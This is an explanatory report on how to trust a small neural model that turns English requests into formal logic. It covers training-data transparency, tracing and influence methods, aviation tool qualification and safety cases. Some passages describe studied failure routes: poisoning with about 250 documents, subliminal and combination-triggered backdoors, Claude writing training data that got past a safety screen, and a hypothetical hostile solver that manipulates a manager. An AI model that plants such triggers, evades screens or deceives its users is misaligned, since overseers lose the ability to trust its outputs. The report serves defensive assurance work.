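A developer can publish a model's weights and still say very little about its training data. Anyone can download GPT-OSS, but *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists it among 46 models for which researchers could find no official summary of the training data. A firm that built its translator on GPT-OSS could switch off any part of the model and still not know whether the training data included any rotas.

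The most open models have versions close in size to a translator. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has one with seven billion parameters, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, has one with eight billion. Other developers have released data that anyone can train on, such as the Common Pile, which contains about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text.

### What a European summary contains

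Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the training content of each new general-purpose model. They have until August 2027 to do so for older models. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), companies name large public datasets, the websites that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10%), and any other AI models that generated training data. They don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle of which covers 1 billion to 10 trillion fragments. The Commission was trying to balance trade secrets against the interests of copyright holders and others with legal rights, and didn't design the template for auditing a translator.

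OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of large companies' summaries. OpenAI names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, which is an enormous archive of web pages. It gives categories of websites, such as legal and government resources, instead of listing the sites. A reader can guess that the model has seen plenty of logic, but can't guess which formulas accompanied sentences of the form "there is a … for every …". The entry on synthetic data is more useful. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models to write some of the training examples.

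Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came out in 2025, OpenAI and Google described the data only briefly in the accompanying documents, as Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four official summaries in January 2026, none from the largest companies. Enforcement began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries.

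The Lab gives the summaries two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ and a D+. The best grades went mostly to small, open projects such as Apertus, which received an A and an A+. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Lab objects that most companies that name Common Crawl don't say which version they used. Common Crawl collects new pages periodically, so without the version nobody can look up which pages a model was trained on.

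A translator's developers would probably start from someone else's model. They would then only have to describe the data they added and name the original model, so the firm would have to follow a chain of summaries. A translator built for one narrow task may not count as a general-purpose model.

### Tracing an output to its source

With the data itself, an auditor can look for the source of a particular output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that does this across trillions of fragments of training text. It works as follows:

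1. Split the model's output into fragments.
2. Starting from each new word, find the longest passage that also occurs somewhere in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of each passage so that it doesn't break off in the middle of a word.
4. Discard any passage that lies inside a longer one.
5. Retrieve the documents that contain the remaining passages, and rank them by how many distinctive words they share with the output.

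*Understanding AI from the Inside* illustrates this with a short biography of Celine Dion, in which one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

The second step is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can find a passage by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the passage, and repeating. Four trillion positions take about 42 halvings, because 2⁴² is about 4.4 trillion.

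The method depends on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the names had been changed. The measure gave 100 points if the true source came first in the results, 50 if it came second, 33 if it came third, and so on. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven fragments, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on passages of more than 15 fragments. Each changed name splits a long match into short pieces, which also appear in many unrelated documents.

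Formal statements are full of such names. If the translator had picked up the shared reading from an example like ∃p ∀w Covers(p, w), a search for ∃t ∀s OnCall(t, s) would match little more than the symbols ∃ and ∀. An auditor could first rename every variable and relation in the data to a standard form, but the search would then match every formula with the same structure. A match also shows only that the model saw a text, which may not have affected the answer.

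### Estimating which examples mattered

*Influence functions* address this by estimating how a model would behave if one example had been missing from its training. The usual estimate is

change in loss on request q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is the missing example. It is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes with each weight, and so how hard z pulls on the weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move, and H⁻¹ converts the missing pull into a shift in the weights. Finally, ∇L(q) converts that shift into a change in the loss on q. If the result is positive, the model would do worse on q without z.

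A model with a single weight shows how accurate this is. Suppose training minimizes the sum of half the squared distances between the weight and the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10. The weight settles at their average, 5. The estimated effect of removing the 10 is its gradient, 5 − 10 = −5, divided by the curvature, which is 4 because there are four numbers. This gives a shift of −1.25, to 3.75. Retraining on the other three numbers gives 3.33, a shift of −1.67, so the estimate has the right direction but only three quarters of the right size.

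In a translator with seven billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so practical methods use approximations. *TRAK* (2023) compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over a handful of trained models, where earlier methods of similar accuracy needed thousands. It also describes a common test, in which researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts, pick out the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning, and check whether the method can find the abstracts that state those facts. This is a better test of search than of influence, because if the model worked out a fact from an abstract that only implied it, a method that correctly named that abstract would score lower.

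The surest way to find out what some examples did is to train the model again without them. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment, so a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 4 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take about 12 days, and each new suspicion would require another run. Repeating only the last stage, in which the model learns to write formulas, takes far less computation, and a small laboratory could easily do it. But a single repetition may not be enough to show what the examples did, because training runs that differ only in their random choices can give different results.

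### A few hundred documents are enough

These tools help an auditor who already has a bad output or a suspicion. An auditor with neither has to search a very large amount of text for problems. Reading 10 trillion fragments at 300 a minute would take more than 60,000 years.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data to plant a backdoor, which would make large datasets fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. They found the same pattern when they poisoned only the fine-tuning data.

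A translator's small size therefore doesn't protect it against this attack, but a small training set makes the planted documents easier to find. If every document is 1,000 fragments long, the largest dataset contains 260 million documents, and an auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 planted ones. In the smallest dataset, with six million documents, the chance is about one in three. The auditor would also have to recognise the document as suspicious.

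Searching the data works better than reading it if the auditor knows what to look for. With the translator's fine-tuning data, a program could count how often each site's name appears with the shared formula, and Harbour would stand out. But if the trigger were an unusual turn of phrase, the auditor would have to think of it before searching for it. Testing has the same difficulty, because random requests are very unlikely to include a rare trigger.

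### Traits that the text doesn't show

A reader could also examine every example, find nothing wrong, and still be mistaken about what the model will learn. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told one language model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then wrote something unrelated, such as continuations of the sequence 845, 778, 982. They trained a second model, the student, on this output. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students sometimes picked up the trait and gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about their favourite animal.

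The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A network with two weights shows why. It multiplies each of its two inputs by one weight and adds the results. Suppose the teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and acquiring a trait moves the teacher's weights to (1, 2). The trait shows up on the input (0, 1), for which the teacher's output is 2.

The student then trains on an unrelated input, (1, 1). The teacher's output is 3 and the student's is 0, so the error is 3. One step of training adds the error times the input, scaled down by a factor of ten, to the student's weights:

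(0, 0) + 0.1 × 3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3)

The student's output on the input that reveals the trait has risen from 0 to 0.3, though the student never trained on that input. If the student had started at (5, 0) instead, its output on (1, 1) would be 5, the error would be −2, and the step would be (−0.2, −0.2). Its output on the trait-revealing input would then fall from 0 to −0.2, away from the teacher's.

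Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for students that share the teacher's starting point. If the teacher has changed only slightly from that point, one small step of training the student to imitate it, on any input, can't move the student's weights in the opposite direction overall. Real training takes many large steps, so the proof suggests why the effect occurs but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

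Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The last two are about the size of a translator. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a few rank-one matrices that are added to each weight matrix. If that is right, developers could avoid the effect by training all the weights, though many use LoRA to adapt small models because it is cheap. The experiments on OpenAI's models can't settle whether LoRA is the cause, because the company doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

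The published experiments concern preferences, languages and misbehaviour, not translation habits. But if a translation habit could pass in this way, a student built on the same base model as its teacher might acquire the teacher's trigger for Harbour from thousands of correct formulas the teacher wrote, even if none of them mentioned Harbour.

### Data that matters only in combination

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that even testing the suspect data on its own can mislead. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for other users. A student trained on both answered in German up to 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael and never when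 it didn't, although none of the training examples contained a German word.

Their explanation is that a model can't learn what the name means if it appears in every example. The harmless lists provide a contrast, so the model learns to associate "Michael" with whatever is unusual about the suspect lists.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained models to name birds using names from 1838 that are no longer in use. After training on these names alone, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the training data also included modern bird names for other users, the figure for messages that mentioned Michael rose to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Gemma-3-4B. An auditor might read all the old names without guessing that they could change how a model talks about other subjects.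 Adding clean data to examples of cheating on tasks had a milder effect, raising the rate of misaligned answers in one setting from 7% to 16%.

This makes it hard to assign blame by retraining. In the German experiment, removing the suspect lists eliminates the backdoor, but so does removing the harmless ones. Someone who removed only the harmless lists would conclude that they were the cause. Influence estimates could be misleading in a similar way, since they are also based on what happens when an example is absent. A firm that buys translation examples from a supplier learns little by training a model on those examples alone. It has to test a model trained on the full mixture, and it may need several training runs, because the strength of the effect varied when Clarke and colleagues repeated their experiments.

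Automatic screens can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data meant to pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when it had enough attempts. Few attackers would have such free access to the screen they wanted to defeat, but the experiment shows that passing a screen is weak evidence that data is safe when its author is capable.

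### The teacher is part of the data

Many capable small models learn partly from text that larger models wrote. Developers of a translator are especially tempted to use such text, because people have written few pairs of English sentences and matching formulas. A developer can have a large model describe formal statements from Lean's library in English, or have it write both the English and the formal statements.

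Some of the habits the student picks up from the teacher will be visible in the training data. If the teacher always gives "there is a … for every …" the shared reading, an auditor can find that in the pairs. Subliminal learning and the bird names are harder to detect, because each example looks fine. To judge the data, the auditor would also need to know which model wrote it and whether that model shares a base with the student. The auditor would need the teacher's instructions too, since in the German experiment the trait came entirely from an instruction to an otherwise ordinary model.

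Developers rarely disclose this much. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, largely on synthetic text. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the section of Microsoft's data summary that covers such text 9% for transparency and 0% for usefulness. Even when a company names the models that generated its synthetic data, readers can't trace the data much further back. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 as one source of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data but doesn't say which version. The AI Accountability Lab found a data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. If a firm used GPT-6 Astra to write training examples for its translator, the translator's full history would include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 and whatever each of them was trained on.

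Developers can lower the risk by choosing a teacher from a different model family, which removes the main condition for subliminal learning. This wouldn't help in cases like the bird names, where there was no teacher.

### Could people write all the data?

A developer can already avoid teachers altogether by training the translator only on open text written by people. Researchers trained Comma, a model with seven billion parameters, on the Common Pile. It performed about as well as Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model trained with a similar amount of computation. But it performed well below newer models of its size such as Qwen3-8B, which had far more training and learned partly from larger models. Specialist translators already did badly in the textbook test, so even a modest loss of ability would be a problem.

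Text written by people isn't necessarily safe either, since people can plant 250 documents on the web. Recent web pages also contain a good deal of unlabelled text by AI models. To avoid it, a developer could use only pages from before such models became common, but the translator's training data would then include nothing written since.

The examples that teach the translator its job take much less work, at least for a firm that only wants rotas. Writing ten thousand pairs at five minutes each would take one person about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. A grammar could supply some of the pairs, since it produces sentences and correct formulas together without any neural network, and people could add the looser wording that managers use. An expert could read the whole set in about four weeks at a minute per pair. Nobody can read all the training data for the base model, which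 has to learn ordinary English from billions or trillions of fragments. The firm could choose a base model with open data, and at least search that data for "Harbour" and retrain if it found something.

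## How much understanding is enough to rely on the translator?

A firm that has tested its translator, searched the training data and studied parts of the network still has to decide what to use it for. Aircraft makers face a similar decision about programs that translate their engineers' designs into code. Regulators let them use some of these programs without knowing how they work, but demand a lot of evidence about others. How much evidence they demand depends on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone checks the output.

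### How aviation qualifies its tools

*Tool qualification* means showing that a software tool is dependable enough to replace work that people would otherwise do or check. The aviation standard for it is DO-330, published in 2011. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-330 as one way to qualify a tool. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) reports that the committee behind the standard wanted to encourage the use of tools, as long as they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced.

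Many tools need no qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody independently verifies its output. For example, a typical project doesn't qualify its compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, because engineers test the finished software anyway.

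If a tool does need qualification, the level depends on what its errors could do and how serious the resulting failure would be. TQL-1 is the strictest of the five levels:

| What an error in the tool could do | Catastrophic failure | Hazardous failure | Major failure | Minor failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mistake into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a mistake, when engineers also use the tool's result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
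| Miss a mistake, when they don't | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. TQL-5 requires no information about the tool's development, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software calls a "full black box" approach. From TQL-4 upwards, the developers must describe everything the tool can do, including any function its users didn't ask for, so that someone can analyse it.

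A translator writes formal statements, so it belongs in the top row. Even if a mistake could cause only a minor failure, an unchecked translator would need TQL-4, and its developers would have to list all its functions, including any quantifier swap at Harbour. Nobody can write such a list for a network with seven billion parameters, so by aviation's standards an unchecked neural translator would presumably not qualify for any use that matters to safety. If someone independently verified every formal statement, the translator would need no qualification.

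The rules also apply to tools that developers use to build other tools. In a separate paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that if a tool can introduce errors into another tool, and nobody verifies its output, it has to meet the same level as the tool it helps to build. For a translator, this would cover the training program and any large model that wrote the training examples. A firm that had GPT-6 Astra write those examples would have to check them or qualify GPT-6 Astra.

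### Proving a compiler correct, or checking what it produces

Compilers are the most thoroughly studied translators in computing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011) spent three years looking for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

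Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Some of these compilers produce software for safety-critical devices. Developers usually test a compiler on a fixed collection of programs, but the researchers concluded that this isn't enough, because such collections rarely include unusual combinations of features.

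They also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof that they preserve a program's meaning, and found six serious bugs in a part the proof didn't cover. One bug affected a comparison that checked whether −1 is at most a number that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false. Two other bugs came from a gap in the mathematical description of the processor, which didn't limit the size of a certain number. The next program in the chain rejected the faulty instructions.

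CompCert's developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no program that it mistranslated. They found mistranslations in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence that a proof can make a translator much more reliable, and that the remaining errors tend to be in the parts the proof doesn't cover.

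The six bugs were in the front end, which reads a programmer's text and works out what it means, and the translator's entire job is to do the same with a manager's English. CompCert's developer could extend the proof because exact rules define what a C program means. English has no such rules, so nobody could prove a translator correct in the same way, even if they understood every weight in it.

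*Translation validation* avoids the need to prove anything about the compiler as a whole. After each run, a separate program compares the input with the output and accepts the output only if it can show that the two have the same meaning. The compiler can be as complicated as its developers like, because a mistake only causes a rejection.

*Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes similar arrangements in aviation. In one, two programs each generate code from the same design, and a checker compares the results. In another, the second program turns the code back into a design, which is the same idea as translating a formal statement back into English. In one of Pothon's examples, the generator that writes the official code needs no qualification, even if a fault in the aircraft's software could be catastrophic. The second generator and the checker together need only TQL-5. This is Pothon's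 own interpretation of the rules. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject but couldn't agree on a paper about it.

Pothon mentions several limits on this approach. It has worked well for simple output, such as configuration data, where someone can define exactly what it should contain. For more complex code, people still have to review some of the output. Engineers also have to test the finished software as thoroughly as if they had written it by hand. And the two generators must differ enough that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. They can't share code libraries, and even writing both in the same programming language might be a problem.

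Two language models can easily have more in common than that. They may have started from the same base model, been trained on much of the same web text, or learned from the same larger model. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, which they suspect is because compilers represent programs so differently internally. But they also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program often failed together. Language models are probably more like Knight and Leveson's programs, since they learn from so much of the same material.

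Disagreements between translators are also harder to interpret when the requests are in English. Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of code that have no defined meaning and 52 kinds whose result the C standard leaves partly open, so that any disagreement between compilers reveals a bug. People don't write English requests that carefully, so two translators could produce different formulas for "there is a technician on call for every site", and both might be reasonable. The disagreement would still be useful, because the system could ask the manager which reading was right.

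### How many mistakes get through

Pothon points out that most errors in a code generator are harmless. If it crashes or writes something the compiler rejects, nobody can build the software. A mistake affects safety only if it changes what the software does and no later step catches it. The number of such mistakes is

undetected mistakes = N × e × m,

where N is the number of requests, e is the share that the translator gets wrong, and m is the share of those mistakes that the checks miss.

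Suppose a firm sends its translator 10,000 requests, 1% of the translations are wrong, and the checks miss 5% of the mistakes. The translator makes 100 mistakes, and 5 of them reach the solver. Now suppose all 100 mistakes are of a kind the checks can't detect. For example, the translator and the model that checks it might both interpret every sentence of the form "there is a … for every …" to mean that one thing is shared by all. Then all 100 mistakes reach the solver, even though the translator is just as accurate as before.

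With the same figures, perfect knowledge of the translator could prevent at most 5 bad statements if the checks let only 5 mistakes through, but it could prevent 100 if the translator and the checks share a blind spot. A firm therefore has most to gain from studying the parts of the network that could cause mistakes its checks would miss.

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If the checks can't see 10 of the 100 mistakes and miss 5% of the other 90, then 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 get through on average. The firm could try to reduce this in several ways:

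| Change | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|
| No change | 14.5 |
| Improve the checks so that they miss 2.5% of the visible mistakes | 12.3 |
| Add a second, equally good check with the same blind spot | 10.2 |
| Find and correct the habit behind the 10 invisible mistakes | 4.5 |
| Add a second, equally good check without the blind spot | 0.7 |

The two rows that add a second check assume that, apart from any shared blind spot, the checks fail independently. Adding a check without the blind spot works even better than correcting the habit, so understanding the network isn't always the best use of effort. But choosing such a check requires knowing that the blind spot exists. Studying the network is one way to find out, but using a checker that works differently, such as an expert or a rule-based program, is less demanding.

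m is hard to measure. A firm could secretly add 100 wrong formulas to those its checks examine and count how many get through. If 5 do, the firm might estimate m at 5%, but that estimate would cover only the kinds of mistakes that the people who wrote the formulas had thought of. For a kind of mistake that neither they nor the checks would recognise, the share that gets through could be close to 100%.

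Checks can also waste experts' time by flagging correct translations. The back-translation method in *claimcheck* wrongly flagged at least 8% of faithful statements. At that rate, the firm's checks would flag about 790 of the 9,900 correct translations along with 95 of the 100 wrong ones. Only about one in nine flagged statements would be wrong, and an expert who kept finding no errors might start to approve them without reading closely.

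### Does anyone have to understand the translator?

Some people would say that nobody should trust the translator without a full account of how it works. The best reason is that a complete account could rule out a rare trigger, which tests can't do. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a related argument about AI in general in *Provably safe systems*. They write that without a mathematical proof that a system is safe, a hostile and very capable AI will probably find and exploit the system's weaknesses. For example, a hostile solver might look for a rota on which the translator misleads the manager.

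Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove such things about language models, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy" for easy verification. They would have AI systems extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that comes with a proof. If this worked, it would be an excellent way to make a translator. But a proof requires an exact statement of what the code should do, and they leave people to write that statement with help from AI. The translator provides exactly that help, so their plan has the same gap as the design it might replace. Even a complete account of the network would show only how it chooses between the two readings of the manager's sentence, and the manager might have meant the one it didn't choose.

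Someone who wants a full account could reply that it doesn't have to settle what the manager meant. The account would be valuable enough if it ruled out hidden functions, such as treating one site differently, and people could check the meaning separately. This is a good reply for uses in which a single hidden function could be disastrous. Requiring a full account for every use is too strict, since aircraft already fly with software from compilers that nobody has proved correct or even qualified.

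A more practical view is that developers should explain the parts of a translator that matter most and rely on tests for the rest. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now work in a similar way, though neither has proposed it as a standard for translators. But people learn little about the parts they haven't explained. Suppose a translator has 1,000 separate behaviours, and researchers choose 100 at random, explain them fully and find no faults. Nearly 30 of the 1,000 could still be faulty, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. In practice, researchers choose behaviours that look easy to explain, so this estimate is too optimistic.

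Researchers can start with the mistakes that the firm's checks are worst at catching, such as swapped quantifiers and dropped exceptions, rather than choosing at random. Gao and colleagues showed that this can work on a small scale when they used their bracket circuit to predict errors on long lists. Partial understanding is most convincing when it leads to predictions like this, and least convincing when a developer cites a few well-explained circuits as evidence that the whole model is safe.

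A third group of writers would let the translator stay opaque and check everything it produces. Von Hippel, in *Proofs, Not Prayers*, calls the general approach "scalable formal oversight". An AI system builds something, such as a calculator app, and must supply a proof that the app has the required properties. An ordinary program then checks the proof. Von Hippel prefers this to changing a model's weights, partly because the same skill can be used for good or harm. Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime when a thief does it but useful when the bank has hired an engineer to find weaknesses, and the model can't distinguish the thief's request from the engineer's.

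In Miranda's version, people check only the formal statement, but they have to understand its definitions and assumptions. If they do this properly, they will catch a swap at Harbour, whatever caused it.

But people may not check the formal statements properly. Miranda's colleagues worry that AI systems write faster than people can read, and that people skim the output and trust it. They have seen students who were sure of a result but couldn't explain it or notice errors in it. Miranda accepts that shallow reading is still a problem, but argues that people have far less to read when they only check the statement. At a minute each, 10,000 formal statements would still take an expert about 167 hours. If language models do the reading instead, people have to trust those models. Von Hippel acknowledges that formal oversight is also limited to things that people can prove or disprove, so it doesn't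 cover a misleading English reply.

People who favour checking can answer that a firm can at least measure how well its checks work. It can plant wrong formulas, rotate its readers, and use checking models from a different developer. It can also check the final answer, as engineers do when they test software from an unqualified compiler. For example, the manager can see whether every site in the rota has a name beside it without reading any logic. Checking the final answer works well for rotas, but much less well for a complicated design whose faults would appear only after years of use.

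Each of these positions is most convincing for a different kind of use, which makes them easier to reconcile. Checking every statement is enough for an ordinary rota, but not if the solver may be hostile and nobody reads what the translator writes.

### A graded standard

The following standard is original to this report. It draws on the aviation rules and the evidence about small models, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. "Low stakes" means that a mistake would be easy to put right, such as sending a technician to the wrong site. "High stakes" means that a mistake could kill someone or do other lasting damage, as in an on-call rota for emergency surgeons.

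| Use | Internal workings | Behaviour | Training data | Does any current model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade 1:** low stakes, and an expert reads every statement | No evidence needed | A trial on real requests, with planted mistakes to test the expert | No evidence needed | Yes, including weak ones, though they waste the expert's time |
| **Grade 2:** low stakes, and an expert reads only flagged statements and a random sample | No evidence needed if the checking model has a different origin and users can recognise a bad answer | At least 300 judged requests without a mistake, including reworded ones, and weights that don't change afterwards | The names of the base model and of any models that wrote training examples | Probably within reach for one narrow task, but there seem to be no published results that show it |
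| **Grade 3:** high stakes, and experts read every statement | Tested explanations of how the model handles the constructions that readers most often get wrong | Hundreds of thousands of judged requests, deliberate attempts to cause failures, and tests on the real solver's answers | All the data, in a form that auditors can search | No. Models such as OLMo 3 and Apertus have suitable data but lack the other evidence |
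| **Grade 4:** high stakes, and nobody reviews the statements | An account of every part that can affect the meaning, for all inputs, or a proof that every formula agrees with a written grammar | A guarantee for every request, not an average | Everything needed to repeat the training, including the data behind any models that wrote examples | No neural network does. A rule-based translator can, for sentences within its grammar |

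The 300 requests in Grade 2 give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, which is the rate assumed in the calculation of undetected mistakes. The requirement to name other models lets the firm choose a checker that doesn't share an ancestor with the translator. Large commercial models translate well enough for Grade 2, but a firm that rents one often can't be sure that its weights stay the same or find out everything that went into its training.

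Grade 3 is stricter than the aviation rules, which require no knowledge of a tool if people verify its output. Engineers can check generated code against an exact design, but experts reviewing a formal statement have only a loose English request to check it against. Reviewers can disagree widely about the same statement, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' textbook test. Such review is too unreliable to be the only protection for an emergency rota, although several experts who discussed each statement might do better.

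The grade needed also depends on the solver. If it is an ordinary scheduling program, the repair firm's requests are low-stakes. But people proposed the interface model as protection against a much more powerful solver, which might try to manipulate the manager through its answers. With such a solver, every request would be high-stakes, even one about a rota for three sites. The design would need at least Grade 3, and Grade 4 if the manager used it without an expert. To reach Grade 4, the designers could use a rule-based translator for both the request and the reply, though it would handle far fewer sentences.

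### How to argue that the evidence is enough

A firm could collect everything in one row of the table and still have only separate test results and documents. Engineers in other industries combine such evidence into a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured argument, which a system's developers can defend, that the system is safe enough to use in a particular context.

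AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations will be difficult, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

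By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Outsiders now examine some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include conflict-of-interest rules, which matter because OpenAI had reportedly discussed buying Goodfire.

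A translator should be an easier subject for a safety case than a leading model. Its job is narrow, and developers can freeze its weights, so it won't become more complex after the tests. For the repair firm's rotas at Grade 2, with an ordinary scheduling program as the solver, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The translator rarely misreads a request | 300 judged requests without a mistake | Managers start to ask for something new, such as holiday rotas |
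| The checks catch most misreadings | Results with planted mistakes, and a checking model from another developer | A kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
| The tested translator is the one in use | Matching fingerprints of the weights, instructions and settings | An update that nobody tested |
| A wrong rota does little harm | The manager can see who is on call and change it | The firm takes over a hospital's emergency rota |

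The right-hand column is as important as the evidence, because people who write a safety case usually want to use the system and may overlook its weaknesses. A reviewer with no stake in the result could ask how the firm would notice each problem in the column. An ordinary program could alert the firm to a new type of request or an untested update, but the firm might have no warning of a mistake that nobody thought to plant until a site had nobody on call. If that would be unacceptable, the firm needs a higher grade, which requires some knowledge of how the translator works.
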